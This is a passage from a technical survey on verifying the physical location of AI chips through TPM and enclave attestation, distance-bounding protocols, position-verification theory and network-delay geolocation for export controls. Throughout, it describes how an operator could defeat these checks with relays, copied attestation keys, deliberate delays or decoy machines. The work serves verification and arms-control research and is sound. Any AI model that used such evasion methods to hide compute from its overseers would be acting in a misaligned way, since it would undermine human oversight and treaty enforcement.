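The paper's argument still seems to leave out an attacker who runs the VM at home and also rents a certified cloud server with the approved software. That server has a virtual TPM with its own sealed key, which works because the server is in the approved state. The VM at home reaches its TPM through the attacker's host, so the host can connect the VM to the cloud server's virtual TPM from the start. The VM would then put the hash of the cloud server's key into its report, and the hash would match. Sealing stops the attacker from moving the key, but it does not by itself stop him from sending requests to the server where the key works.

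Two additions could close this gap. The approved software on the cloud server could refuse to answer for VMs on other machines. The provider could also record which processor and TPM are in the same machine, since Intel's reports already identify the processor. The paper mentions the processor's identifier as part of the binding, but its list of checks does not include looking up the recorded pair.

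The formal proof in *Proof of Cloud* does not cover a relay to a second approved server with a working key of its own. It rules out a relay to another machine on the grounds that the machine lacks the sealed key or cannot unseal it. The proof uses universal composability, a method that compares a protocol with an ideal system that has the desired property by definition. The protocol is secure if no outside observer can tell the two apart. Here, the ideal system is a TEE that can truthfully report that it is in the cloud. The paper also labels the argument a sketch, and one step relies on a conjecture from AGATE, the framework used to model TEEs.

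The added delay is small. On Google Cloud, over 500 runs of each operation, a virtual TPM took about 0.3 seconds to produce a signed statement and a physical TPM about 0.55 seconds. Intel's attestation took 0.05 seconds in a Google Cloud VM but 1.1 seconds on a local bare-metal server, and comparing the measurements took about 0.2 seconds. The paper estimates a total of roughly 0.6 seconds, which fits the managed scenario. The bare-metal figures add up to nearly 1.9 seconds if the steps run one after another, although the TPM and the processor can work in parallel.

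Availability is a bigger obstacle than speed. Of the five cloud providers the paper compares, only Google offered everything needed for both scenarios. Providers would have to issue suitable certificates for their TPMs and keep virtual TPM keys unique. If someone clones a VM together with its key, two VMs can present the same identity, so the paper suggests a public register where verifiers can check for duplicates.

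### Endorsing the processor directly

A simpler option is for the data-centre owner to certify the processor itself, which removes the need to prove that a TPM is next to it. Rezabek and colleagues suggested that cloud providers publish the identifiers of their Intel processors so that customers could look up the one in an attestation. They noted that a VM's identifier changes if the provider moves the VM to another machine, so the customer would need a new attestation after each move.

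Sakurai turns this idea into a certificate system called TEE Anchor. When an organisation installs a server, its administrator reads the processor's identifier from a signed attestation or the manufacturer's certificate. The organisation then signs a certificate containing the identifier. A verifier carries out the usual attestation and checks that its identifier matches the one in the organisation's certificate. An attacker can download the certificate for a machine in the data centre, but the attestation from his own machine will contain a different identifier.

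This works even if the attacker has extracted an attestation key from his own processor, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to his processor's identifier. Sakurai chose the identifier over the attestation key because attestation keys change with security updates, and the organisation would have to issue new certificates each time. When the organisation sells or retires a machine, it can revoke the certificate it issued for that machine without waiting for the manufacturer.

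TEE Anchor added about 5 milliseconds to verification in Sakurai's tests on Intel hardware. It also supports AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's equivalent, although Sakurai had to test the Arm version in an emulator. But it gives the verifier less information than *Proof of Cloud* does. A certificate that identifies a processor's owner contains no information about the hypervisor running on that processor, and a malicious hypervisor can sometimes extract secrets from a VM without physical access. *Proof of Cloud* therefore treats ownership certificates and host measurements as complementary.

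The certificate also doesn't include the processor's location. It shows that the organisation claims the processor, so the verifier has to trust that the organisation keeps it somewhere secure. If someone steals the server, the certificate remains valid until the organisation notices and revokes it.

### Deriving the same key on one machine

*PRA-TLS* uses a secret inside the processor instead of the owner's certificate. It concerns Intel's SGX, which protects part of an application in an enclave, a small TEE for a single program. The rest of the application runs outside the enclave and can be malicious even when the enclave is genuine, so a separate program called the attester daemon measures that part and obtains a signed statement from the TPM.

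The enclave can reach the daemon only through the application it is checking. A malicious application could forward the request to another computer with an honest copy of the application and return that computer's evidence. To detect this, the daemon has its own enclave. SGX lets enclaves derive a sealing key from a secret in the processor and the identity of whoever signed the enclave's code. Two enclaves from the same signer derive the same key *K* if and only if they run on the same machine.

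The daemon's enclave encrypts the verifier's nonce *n* with *K* and returns the result. The application's enclave performs the same encryption and compares:

Enc(*K*, *n*) from the daemon = Enc(*K*, *n*) computed locally

If they match, both enclaves are on one machine. The remote verifier never sees *K*, so it depends on the application's enclave to compare them correctly. It can trust the enclave to do so because the attestation covers the enclave's code.

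In the protocol as described, though, the encrypted value includes the nonce but not the TPM statement that accompanies it. A malicious application could apparently send the nonce to both computers, then combine the local daemon's encrypted nonce, which would pass the comparison, with the other computer's TPM statement and application measurement. The verifier would detect this if it knew which TPM key to expect from this machine, but not if it accepted both computers' keys. Encrypting a hash of the TPM statement together with the nonce should prevent this.

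*PRA-TLS* reports that Tamarin, another automated protocol checker, verified its protection against relays. The two properties it checked are that both enclaves derived the same key for the nonce and that the application's enclave completed its comparison before the verifier accepted. Neither property requires the TPM statement to come from the machine where those enclaves ran, so the result does not rule out the combination described above.

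The protocol also requires trust in the operating system's kernel, which SGX normally does not, and it assumes that attackers cannot move the TPM to another computer. A connection took a median of 1.3 seconds to set up, compared with 2.8 milliseconds for ordinary TLS. That may be acceptable for a long session but would be slow for a service with many short ones.

### The GPU and the processor beside it

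For AI workloads, the verifier also needs to know which GPU the confidential VM is using. The GPU's report does not identify the processor beside it, so software links the two. The program that checks the GPU can run inside the VM, where the processor's measurements can cover it. If that program starts the workload only after the GPU passes, a remote verifier can infer that the VM found a genuine GPU.

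The VM could make this tie explicit in the way that *Proof of Cloud* does for a TPM key, by hashing the GPU's report into its own:

report data = Hash(*n* ‖ GPU report)

The verifier would then know that this VM received this GPU's report in answer to the current challenge. The VM also needs an encrypted session with the same GPU. Otherwise the host could use one GPU for the check and connect another for the work.

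None of this proves that the GPU and the processor are in the same server. The host controls the path between them and could relay the encrypted messages to a GPU elsewhere, though this might be slow. The methods for TPMs and enclaves are hard to apply here. A GPU's report has no record of the VM's start-up to compare with the processor's registers. The two chips also usually come from different manufacturers and share no built-in secret from which to derive a common key.

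A record that pairs each GPU's identifier with a processor's identifier would help, but someone has to compile it and update it when technicians replace parts. It would also cover only the GPUs that the operator declares.

### When the owner is the party under inspection

*Proof of Cloud* treats the data-centre owner as a neutral third party, on the grounds that a cloud provider would lose more in reputation and future revenue by tampering with customers' servers than it could gain. This is plausible for a bank's customers, who want protection from the bank's staff or outsiders and have no particular reason to distrust the cloud company. Sakurai makes a similar assumption by excluding attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines.

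Neither assumption holds when the verifier is checking the data centre's owner, O. O issues the certificates, so it can certify a TPM and then install it in another building, or sign a processor's identifier without disclosing where the processor is. O can also open its own servers and attack the hardware to extract keys, which both systems assume will not happen. The economic argument is weaker too, because a government that wants to hide a training run from a treaty partner may value the result far more than its reputation as a hosting company.

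The shared key in *PRA-TLS* depends less on the owner, O, because it comes from the processor and needs no certificate from O. But a verifier can use it only to check that two enclaves run on the same machine, and learns nothing from it about O's other machines.

These methods are more useful when the party under inspection rents its computers. A cloud company could certify the machines that an AI developer uses, and the developer could not move or tamper with them. The verifier would still have to ask whether the cloud company is independent of the developer, particularly if the developer provides much of the company's revenue or if both answer to the same government.

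Where the owner cannot be neutral, someone else has to certify the hardware. Sakurai describes the Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of organisations that keeps a joint record of processor identifiers and their physical locations. Adding a machine requires a majority vote and evidence that is hard to produce, such as members witnessing the machine in person. *Proof of Cloud* also suggests that a trusted authority could vouch for machines outside the cloud by combining attestation with tamper-evident enclosures and records of intrusion. In both cases, the certificate's reliability depends on how well the hardware was examined and on what prevents the owner from moving the chip afterwards.

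## Distance bounding

Certificates and registries require the verifier to trust whoever issues them, which is a problem when the data centre's owner is the one being inspected. With distance bounding, the verifier takes its own measurement. It sends a challenge to a chip, times the reply and uses the speed of light to calculate the chip's maximum distance. If operator O forwards the challenge to a compliant machine elsewhere, the longer round trip delays the reply.

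Distance-bounding protocols use equipment near the chip and aim for a precision of metres or better, whereas timing over the internet can at best place it within a region.

### The speed-of-light limit

Suppose the verifier's device is at distance *d* from a chip. A challenge takes at least *d*/*c* to reach the chip, where *c* is the speed of light. The chip spends a time *t* producing its answer, which takes at least another *d*/*c* to return. The round-trip time *T* is therefore at least 2*d*/*c* + *t*, so

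*d* ≤ *c*(*T* − *t*)/2

This is an upper limit because a signal can take a detour or be delayed. O can make a chip seem farther away than it is by delaying its replies. To make it seem closer, O would need a signal faster than light or a chip that answers in less than *t*.

The verifier therefore has to know *t* precisely. Light travels 30 cm in a nanosecond and the signal makes the trip twice, so an error of one nanosecond in *t* shifts the limit by 15 cm. An error of one microsecond shifts it by 150 m, and one millisecond by 150 km. If the verifier assumes a chip needs 10 microseconds and O has one that needs only 9, O can use the spare microsecond for a relay to a chip 150 m farther away. Setting *t* to zero removes this risk, but then the verifier can only establish that a chip that takes 10 microseconds to answer is within 1.5 km, even if it is on the same desk.

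Hancke and Kuhn (2005), in *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol*, conclude that the processing time must be short and predictable. They also explain why the signal must be fast. An earlier system called Echo sent its challenge by radio and received the reply by ultrasound. Sound is about a million times slower than light, so simple hardware can time it accurately. However, an attacker can place one device near the verifier and link it by radio to another far away. Because radio is so much faster than sound, the link adds almost nothing to the measured delay.

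### Timing single bits

A signature takes too long, and its duration varies too much, to be part of the timed exchange. Brands and Chaum (1994), in *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, avoided the problem by timing only single bits and doing the cryptography before and after. Their protocol, which they presented in 1993, was the first of its kind. In the version for a verifier that does not trust the chip to wait for each challenge, it works as follows:

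1. The chip picks *n* random bits, *M*₁ to *M*ₙ, and sends the verifier a hash of them. This commits the chip to its choice without revealing the bits.
2. The verifier sends a random bit *C*ᵢ. The chip immediately returns *R*ᵢ = *C*ᵢ ⊕ *M*ᵢ, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The verifier records the round-trip time, and they repeat this for all *n* bits.
3. The chip reveals *M* and signs all the challenges and replies. The verifier checks *M* against the hash, then checks the replies, the signature and the times.

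The commitment prevents a distant chip from replying early. Without it, the chip could send a random bit before the challenge arrived and afterwards choose an *M*ᵢ that made the bit correct.

The signature prevents a relay. Suppose O has a device beside the verifier and the genuine chip is far away. The device has no time to forward *C*ᵢ and wait for the answer, so O has to guess. O can send the chip a guessed challenge in advance, which reveals *M*ᵢ and allows a correct reply to the verifier. But the chip then signs the guessed challenge, and the signature fails if the guess was wrong. Alternatively, O's device can send the verifier a guessed reply and forward the real challenge late, in which case the chip signs a reply that may differ from the guess. Both methods succeed half the time in each round, so the chance of passing all *n* rounds is

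(1/2)ⁿ

With 32 rounds, this is about 2 in 10 billion. The signature can take as long as the chip needs because the verifier doesn't time it.

### A simpler protocol for weak devices

Hancke and Kuhn designed their protocol for contactless cards, which have little computing power and may be unable to produce signatures. The card and the verifier share a secret key *K*. The verifier sends a nonce *N*, and both sides use it to calculate two strings of *n* bits each:

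*R*⁰ ‖ *R*¹ = *h*(*K*, *N*)

where *h* is a function whose output looks random to anyone without *K*. This can take several milliseconds, but the timed part starts only afterwards. In each round the verifier sends a random bit. If the bit is 0, the card replies with the next bit of *R*⁰, and if it is 1, with the next bit of *R*¹. The card destroys the bit it did not send. Choosing between two stored bits takes only a few logic gates, so the delay is tiny and nearly constant.

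An attacker can again query the card in advance with a guessed challenge. Half the time the guess is right and he obtains the bit he needs. Otherwise the card has destroyed that bit, so he has to guess the reply, and he is right in half of those cases. His chance in each round is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and his chance of passing all *n* rounds is

(3/4)ⁿ

With 32 rounds, O's chance of passing is about 1 in 10,000, which is too high if O can try repeatedly without consequences. The verifier needs 78 rounds to get at least the security of 32 rounds of Brands and Chaum's protocol.

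The attacker could learn every bit by running the protocol twice with the same nonce and sending opposite challenges the second time. Hancke and Kuhn considered this a real danger because a contactless card takes its clock signal from the reader, so a malicious reader could speed the card up and fit in two runs. They proposed either a filter that blocks abnormal clock speeds or a second nonce from the card. An AI chip that generates its own random numbers could use the second remedy.

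The shared key has a disadvantage for international agreements. A verifier who knows *K* can calculate all the correct replies, so a record of the exchange is no evidence to anyone who distrusts the verifier. Brands and Chaum's signature proves to others that the chip took part, but they would still have to trust the verifier about the times.

Either protocol also needs a connection that allows precise timing. Hancke and Kuhn point out that by the time a message reaches ordinary software, error correction, retransmission and other processing have made its arrival time imprecise. The radio channel's bandwidth also limits precision. A channel with bandwidth *B* can resolve distances of roughly *c*/*B*, so a common standard for contactless cards, with a data bandwidth of about 300 kHz, can resolve only around a kilometre. Hancke and Kuhn therefore proposed sending the timed bits as very short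 radio pulses, which can resolve centimetres.

The same reasoning suggests that an AI chip would need a small dedicated circuit with a direct link to the verifier's device. Messages that pass through the GPU's driver and the host's network, both of which O controls, would pick up unpredictable delays.

### Relaying operators and colluding provers

The literature calls the party whose distance is in question the prover, and distinguishes four ways to cheat:

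| Attack | How it works | Example with AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Distance fraud | A dishonest prover, without help, makes itself seem closer than it is. | O modifies a distant chip so that it replies before each challenge arrives. |
| Mafia fraud | An attacker makes a distant, honest prover seem close by sitting between it and the verifier. | O forwards challenges to a genuine chip in another building. |
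| Terrorist fraud | A distant, dishonest prover helps an accomplice near the verifier to pass, but keeps its private key to itself. | O has a distant chip's key, calculates the replies for one session and sends them ahead to a device near the verifier. |
| Distance hijacking | A distant, dishonest prover takes credit for the timed replies of an honest device near the verifier. | O lets another company's chip answer the timed challenges, then signs the result with a key copied from its own chip. |

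As long as the attestation key stays inside an unmodified chip, the chip is an honest prover even though its owner, O, is dishonest. O can forward, delay or guess messages, but cannot make the chip reply early or sign false challenges. This is mafia fraud, so the probabilities above apply.

If O has copied the key, O is a dishonest prover. A small computer beside the verifier's device can use the copy to answer every challenge in time, even if the original chip is on another continent. Hancke and Kuhn exclude this case by assuming that the prover has no partner closer to the verifier, and they note that neither version of Brands and Chaum's protocol prevents it. To detect a copied key, the verifier needs evidence that software cannot reproduce, possibly including run times that vary between individual chips.

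Some protocols address dishonest provers. *Distance-Bounding Proof of Knowledge to Avoid Real-Time Attacks* links the timed bits to the prover's private key to prevent terrorist fraud. In Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, a prover can give an accomplice *R*⁰ and *R*¹ for a single session without revealing *K*. Linking the bits to the private key means that the same help would reveal the key. The defence assumes that the prover would never disclose its private key. That is plausible for someone lending out an access card, but O owns the equipment at both ends and loses nothing by copying a key from one of its machines to another.

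Whether distance hijacking works depends more on the protocol. The timed bits in Brands and Chaum's version do not involve the signing key, so O can let a nearby chip complete the exchange and then replace that chip's signature with its own. In Hancke and Kuhn's version the replies depend on *K*, so a chip with a different key would give wrong answers. However, an operator with a copied key has little reason to use someone else's chip, because it can place the copy near the verifier.

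Even if the key is intact, the distance bound applies only to the chip that holds the key. A 15 m radius around the verifier's device can include hundreds of GPUs, so O could put compliant machine A there to answer for machine B in the next rack. To identify the chip in a particular server, the verifier would need nanosecond timing precision and a device right beside the chip.

### Why slow signers are a problem

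A TPM has no circuit for answering single-bit challenges, so the verifier can only request complete operations, such as signing a statement. In 2008 these took half a second or more, long enough for light to circle the Earth about four times. Parno reported that the time varied considerably, both on a single TPM and between brands.

If the verifier sets *t* to zero, half a second gives a limit of 75,000 km, which covers every point on Earth. Subtracting the expected signing time would solve this if every TPM took exactly the same time. But if O finds a TPM that is 10 percent faster than the verifier expects, the spare 50 milliseconds allow a relay over 7,500 km. TPMs have not become much faster since then. *Proof of Cloud* measured 0.55 seconds.

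Chakraborty and colleagues discuss distance bounding as one of two ways to tie their removable SIM-card TPM to a particular phone. On Android, commands to the SIM card first pass through the processor that handles the phone's radio, which would add delay to any timing measurement.

### Timing a TPM with a smart card

Fink, Sherman and colleagues nevertheless tried to detect relays with an ordinary TPM in *Catching the Cuckoo* (2011). They asked the TPM for many signatures in a row and looked for a small delay in the total time.

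Their example is a public kiosk, such as a voting terminal. The attacker steals the genuine kiosk, leaves an imposter in its place and connects the two. Unlike Parno's Alice, the user already has the public key of the kiosk's TPM. This does not help her, because the imposter forwards her challenges to the stolen kiosk, which signs them with the right key. She uses a smart card to run this test:

1. The card sends a nonce, and the TPM returns a signed reading of its internal clock.
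2. The card asks for a quote, which is a signed copy of the TPM's registers, and includes a fresh nonce. It repeats this a fixed number of times.
3. The TPM signs a second clock reading.
4. The card checks the signatures and the register values. It then compares the time between the two clock readings with times recorded earlier under clean conditions.
5. If everything is in order, the card releases a passphrase that the user recognises. Otherwise it releases a different one as a warning.

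The card doesn't need an accurate clock because it uses the TPM's. A relay has to carry every request and reply between the imposter and the stolen kiosk, so the relay's delay adds up over the run.

Fink and colleagues timed the TPM and the smart cards separately and combined the results. They did not build the complete system or test it against a relay. A TPM in a Dell desktop took about 149 seconds to answer 200 requests, or about 0.75 seconds each. The smart cards took either 1.4 or 2.0 seconds for 200 messages.

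The TPM was slow but surprisingly consistent. Within the largest cluster of results, the combined standard deviation was only 0.5 milliseconds for the whole run. Fink and colleagues set the alarm threshold at 0.82 milliseconds above the average, which a run without a relay should exceed about 5 percent of the time. The 200 exchanges involve about 1.5 megabytes of data. They calculated that a relay would need a speed of at least 14.8 gigabits per second to transfer that much without adding more than 0.82 milliseconds. Wireless connections of the time were slower than that, and they expected a simple inspection of the kiosk to reveal a cable.

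Fink and colleagues did not measure error rates, and the 5 percent figure is probably too optimistic. The TPM's times fell into clusters 4 milliseconds apart, which they attributed to interruptions by other devices and operating system scheduling. An honest run in a slower cluster would set off the alarm, and they considered false alarms likely. If the verifier raised the threshold enough to accept the next cluster, it would also accept relays at about 2.5 gigabits per second, by the same calculation. Missed attacks are also likely near the limit. A relay that added exactly 0.82 milliseconds would pass about half the time, because its times would be centred on the original threshold.

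The figure of 14.8 gigabits per second accounts for the amount of data but not the distance it travels. Dividing 0.82 milliseconds among 200 exchanges leaves about 4 microseconds for each, so even a connection with unlimited bandwidth could be no longer than about 600 m. The method might therefore expose a relay to another city. It would be much less useful against O, whose machines may be in the same building and whose internal network is probably far faster than 14.8 gigabits per second.

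### Attaching a trusted device

ProximiTEE, a system by Dhar and colleagues, attaches a small trusted device to the computer and times the replies of an SGX enclave. An enclave suits this better than a TPM because it runs on the main processor, which is much faster, and can establish a secret key with the device beforehand, so the timed replies don't need signatures.

The enclave still depends on the host's operating system to deliver its messages. Malicious software cannot make the connection faster than the hardware allows, but the verifier must allow some margin for normal variation in the delay. Even a few microseconds lets light reach another building and return. That margin is acceptable if the attacker's other machine is across the internet, as in the usual cuckoo attack, but O could put it in the next rack.

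The verifier also has to know which computer the device is attached to. This is easy for someone protecting her own server, since she can plug the device in herself. It is harder for an inspector, because O could move the device from B to A as soon as the inspector leaves. The inspector would need to fix the device in place and check later that nobody has disturbed it.

### The impossibility result

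A single time measurement places a chip within a sphere around the verifier. Several verifiers in different places can narrow this to the region where their spheres overlap. *Position Based Cryptography* (Chandran, Goyal and colleagues, 2009) proves that no protocol using classical (non-quantum) messages can confirm a position this way if several dishonest devices work together.

The proof is an attack that works against every such protocol. In the simplest case, the claimed position *P* lies on the line between two verifiers, *V*₁ and *V*₂. The attacker has no device at *P* but places device *D*₁ between *V*₁ and *P*, and device *D*₂ between *P* and *V*₂, each at a distance from *P* that light covers in time α. The verifiers time their challenges so that both would reach *P* at time 0.

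- At time −α, each device receives the challenge from the verifier on its side and sends a copy to the other device.
- At time α, the copies arrive, since the devices are 2α apart. Both devices now know both challenges and can calculate the correct reply.
- Each device immediately sends the reply to the verifier on its side.

An honest chip at *P* would have replied at time 0, and its reply would have passed *D*₁ and *D*₂ at time α. The attacker's replies leave *D*₁ and *D*₂ at time α too, so both verifiers receive the correct reply at the correct time.

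Chandran and colleagues extend this to any number of verifiers in three dimensions and to protocols with many messages. The attacker needs at most one device per verifier. The devices run the honest chip's part of the protocol a little later and a little closer to the verifiers. This doesn't require breaking any cryptography, so stronger cryptography does not help. Some earlier proposals relied on hiding the verifiers' positions. Colluding devices can defeat these too, with a separate and subtler attack, at least when the prover learns whether it has passed.

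The theorem assumes that a prover has no credential except its position, or that the attacker's devices have copies of the prover's credentials. Chandran and colleagues mention that verifiers could avoid the problem by giving each prover tamper-proof, unclonable hardware that contains a secret. A chip with an attestation key is meant to be such hardware. While the key exists in only one chip, *D*₁ and *D*₂ cannot both calculate the reply. Once O has extracted the key, both devices can have it, and adding verifiers or improving the clocks will not restore security.

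Timing still gives the verifiers some information in that case. *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices* (Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates where colluding devices would have to be to answer two verifiers in time. In the symmetric case, the region is an ellipsoid that contains both verifiers. Devices outside it cannot pass, so the verifiers learn that someone with the key is in the general area, but not whether they are in the claimed building.

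### Limited storage and quantum messages

Chandran and colleagues also showed that their result can be avoided by assuming that the attackers can store only a limited amount of data. In one dimension, *V*₁ broadcasts a very long random string and *V*₂ sends a short key that selects parts of it, timed so that both arrive at *P* together. A chip at *P* can use the key to pick out the right parts as the string passes and reply at once. An attacker between *V*₁ and *P* sees the string before he has the key, so he doesn't know which parts to keep, and he can't store the whole string.

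*Position-Based Cryptography And Multiparty Communication Complexity* (2017) points out that the security proofs need another strong assumption, that an attacker cannot compute joint functions of the data he receives. The storage limit is also hard to justify for an AI operator, whose data centres can record enormous amounts of data quickly.

Quantum protocols rely on the fact that nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. In the basic version, one verifier sends the chip a single quantum particle, and ordinary messages from both verifiers determine how to measure it. *D*₁ and *D*₂ can still exchange copies of the ordinary messages, but only one of them can have the particle. That device must either measure the particle before it knows which measurement to make or wait for both messages, in which case its result reaches the farther verifier too late.

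Quantum position verification is not a complete solution either. *Arbitrarily Loss-Tolerant Quantum Position Verification in a Single Execution* (2026) notes that the basic protocol fails completely if the attackers share one pair of entangled particles, whose measurement results are linked even at a distance. According to Kavuri and colleagues, no quantum protocol is secure against attackers with unlimited entanglement, but longer challenges can increase the amount they need. Photons also get lost on the way, especially over longer distances. One remedy is to require the prover to report whether a photon has arrived before learning which measurement to make, so the prover cannot blame inconvenient results on a lost photon.

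Kavuri and colleagues tested a protocol with two verifiers 195 m apart. They ran it 335 times over two days, for two or four minutes each time. The protocol confined the prover to a volume about 4.5 times smaller than a classical protocol with the same delays could guarantee against colluding attackers. The verifiers did not have to trust the quantum equipment, but the experiment was secure only against attackers with very little entanglement.

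Kon, Kaleoglu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Classical Verifier Position Verification from Non-Local Games*, propose a design in which the verifiers send only ordinary messages, so no particles have to travel between them and the prover. The prover has several entangled quantum devices, which could all be in one data centre. Kon and colleagues suggest using the protocol to check that data stays in a permitted region. Their security proof assumes that attackers stay outside the protected area and can evaluate the hash functions that produce the challenges only a limited number of times.

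For AI chips, these experiments and proposals have a more basic limitation. A successful test shows only that a quantum device operated in the target region. GPUs are not quantum devices, so O could install the required equipment in the declared data centre and keep the GPUs somewhere else. The verifier would still need a way to bind the GPUs to that equipment.

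## Locating AI chips by network delay

The most precise forms of distance bounding need a dedicated circuit in the chip and a trusted device close to it. In a cheaper method, a server at a known location, called a landmark, sends a challenge over the internet to a chip in an ordinary data centre and times the signed reply. This usually narrows the chip's position to tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is too coarse to tell one rack from the next but can show that a chip sold to a company in Singapore is not in China.

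Brass and Aarne (2024) proposed this method in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), and later proposals build on their work. They wanted to help enforce US export controls, because officials have no reliable way to find out where an exported chip ends up. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, also of IAPS, describes the usual smuggling route, in which a shell company or distributor imports the chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them to China.

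Satellite positioning would be far more precise than network delay, but Brass and Aarne advise against relying on it. The signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre, and civilian GPS signals are easy to fake. One group of researchers faked them with about $200 of equipment. A chip that received fake signals would use its genuine key to sign the wrong position.

An anonymous design note, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests supplementing network timing near borders with authenticated signals from Europe's Galileo satellites. Authentication shows that a satellite sent the signal, but not where the chip received it. An operator might record the signal in one place and replay it in another. Brass and Aarne suspect that even encrypted satellite systems have this weakness.

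### From round trips to a map

The scheme has five steps:

1. The verifier sets up landmarks in several cities, either on its own servers or on rented ones.
2. The chip connects to one landmark and identifies itself with its factory certificate. That landmark passes the chip's network address to others near the location its owner has declared.
3. Each landmark sends a fresh nonce, and the chip returns it signed with its attestation key. The landmark measures the round-trip time on its own clock, so the chip's clock does not matter.
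4. Each landmark repeats the exchange and keeps the shortest time. Congestion can lengthen a round trip, but nothing can shorten it below what the distance requires, so the shortest time contains the least noise. The design note suggests about 20 repetitions.
5. Each landmark converts its shortest time into a maximum distance and draws a disc with that radius around itself. The chip must be inside every disc, so it is somewhere in the area where they overlap.

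The conversion uses the distance-bounding formula, with the speed of the signal in place of *c*. Light travels at about 200,000 km per second in optical fibre and 300,000 km per second in a vacuum. If the verifier sets the chip's processing time to zero and measures the round-trip time *T* in milliseconds, the limits are

- *d* ≤ 100 km × *T* through fibre
- *d* ≤ 150 km × *T* at the speed of light in a vacuum

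Suppose operator O has bought a chip for a data centre in Singapore, and a landmark in the city measures a shortest round trip of 4 ms. The chip is within 400 km of the landmark if the signal travelled through fibre, or 600 km if O managed to send it at the speed of light. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away. A reply from there would take at least 26 ms through fibre, or 17 ms at the speed of light, so the chip is not in Shenzhen.

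Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore, is also inside the disc, so the 4 ms reading does not prove that the chip is in Singapore. If a second landmark in Kuala Lumpur measures 1.5 ms, the chip is within 150 km of that city at fibre speed, or 225 km at the speed of light in a vacuum, so O has moved it to Malaysia.

Brass and Aarne distinguish finding a chip that could be anywhere in the world from ruling out that it is in a restricted country. Finding the chip requires landmarks in many directions and a lot of calculation, but ruling out a country can be done with one landmark and a fast enough reply. Sanya, on the Chinese island of Hainan, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply to the Singapore landmark in less than 20 ms (13 ms if the signal travels at the speed of light) would rule out Sanya and everywhere farther away.

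### The check locates the key

The round-trip time depends on the distance to the device that signed the nonce. If the attestation key is still inside its chip, the landmark has measured the distance to the chip, and O cannot use a relay to make the chip look closer, because a relay can only add delay. Suppose O moves the chip to Shenzhen and leaves a small server in Singapore to receive the challenges. The server has no key, so it has to forward each nonce to Shenzhen and wait for the signature. The reply takes at least 17 ms, no matter how fast the server is.

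This works only if every timed reply requires the key. Answering an ordinary ping doesn't require it, so O's server in Singapore could reply to pings within a millisecond and forward only the initial identity check to Shenzhen.

An encrypted connection does not by itself solve this. The design note proposes that the chip open a TLS connection to each landmark, which then measures the delay. GPUs generally cannot run such a protocol, so the host machine's processor does it for them. If the host holds the connection's key, O could put the host in Singapore and the GPU in Shenzhen. The GPU would sign once, without a time limit, and the host would answer all the timed messages, so the landmarks would locate the host instead of the GPU. To prevent this, the design note requires the host to pass on only messages that the GPU has signed. The landmarks would have to enforce that rule for the timed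 replies as well as the login.

Kohls and Diaz (2021), in *VerLoc*, a system for checking the locations of servers, describe a faster alternative to a signature. The two devices agree on a secret *s* in advance. When one sends a nonce *n*, the other replies with

H(*s* ‖ *n*)

where H is a hash function. The nonce stops a device from replying before the challenge arrives, and the secret stops another device along the route from replying in its place. For an AI chip, *s* would have to stay in the GPU's protected hardware, where the host cannot read it.

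Even a perfect measurement locates only the chip that answers. O can leave compliant machine A in Singapore, where it will pass every check, while machine B trains a model in Shenzhen. The verifier will notice only if B's chip has to answer too. If that chip is in a registry of exported chips, the verifier can request a reply that requires its key. A cannot supply this reply, so it will come from B late or not at all.

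If B's chip was made in China, the verifier has no key to ask for. The design note does not cover such chips, or customers in restricted countries who rent chips in permitted ones. In the rental case, every chip is where its owner declared it, so the location check passes.

The chip must also be switched on and connected. The check starts only once someone has installed the chip in a data centre, so it cannot detect a diversion during shipping or storage (Avellar and Grunewald, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026). Like other forms of distance bounding, it also fails if O has extracted the attestation key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) tries to solve this last problem by using physical differences between chips, which a later section covers.

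### Why a long delay proves nothing

A long round trip can have many innocent causes. Brass and Aarne describe a packet from Moscow to a web server in New York that went through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. It travelled 11,050 km, although the direct distance is about 7,500 km. They also report an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a round trip above 200 ms does not exclude any location.

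O can also delay replies deliberately. This enlarges every disc, so the chip could be almost anywhere. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) suggests that an unusually wide range of possible locations could be a warning sign. That is reasonable for a data centre with a good connection, but the verifier cannot tell from timing alone whether O or a bad route caused the delay.

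Added delays are more dangerous when the verifier estimates a position from the delays it measures. The verifier then assumes that a longer delay means a greater distance, so O can shift the estimate by delaying replies to some landmarks more than others. Brass and Aarne cite experiments by Gill and colleagues (2010) in which added delays moved a device's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. Discs do not have this weakness, because a delay makes a disc larger and the larger disc still contains the chip's true position.

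Brass and Aarne therefore recommend a fixed time limit. If the reply takes longer, the verifier records that it cannot rule out that the chip is in a restricted country. That is a reason to investigate, but it falls well short of proof of smuggling. In practice, the owner has to provide a connection fast enough for the reply to arrive within the limit.

Their case study uses real internet delays to a landmark in Osaka. A chip in Tokyo has a one-way delay of 4.665 ms, which places it within a disc of radius 933 km around Osaka. The disc does not reach China. It does reach North Korea, but they consider that location very unlikely because the country has such poor internet connections. In the other scenario, a Japanese company has resold its chip to a buyer in Shanghai. The one-way delay is now 24.24 ms, so the disc has a radius of 4,848 km. It includes both Shanghai and all of Japan, so the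 verifier learns only that the chip could be in China.

The Tokyo result depends on the signal having travelled through fibre. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the same delay would allow a distance of 1,400 km, just enough to include Shanghai. An honest owner in Tokyo then couldn't show that the chip was not in Shanghai. After experiments with real delays, Brass and Aarne thought this kind of failure might happen in more than half of cases if verifiers used the vacuum speed.

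### Where the operator can gain time

Each millisecond that the verifier allows for anything other than travel gives O up to 100 km of fibre.

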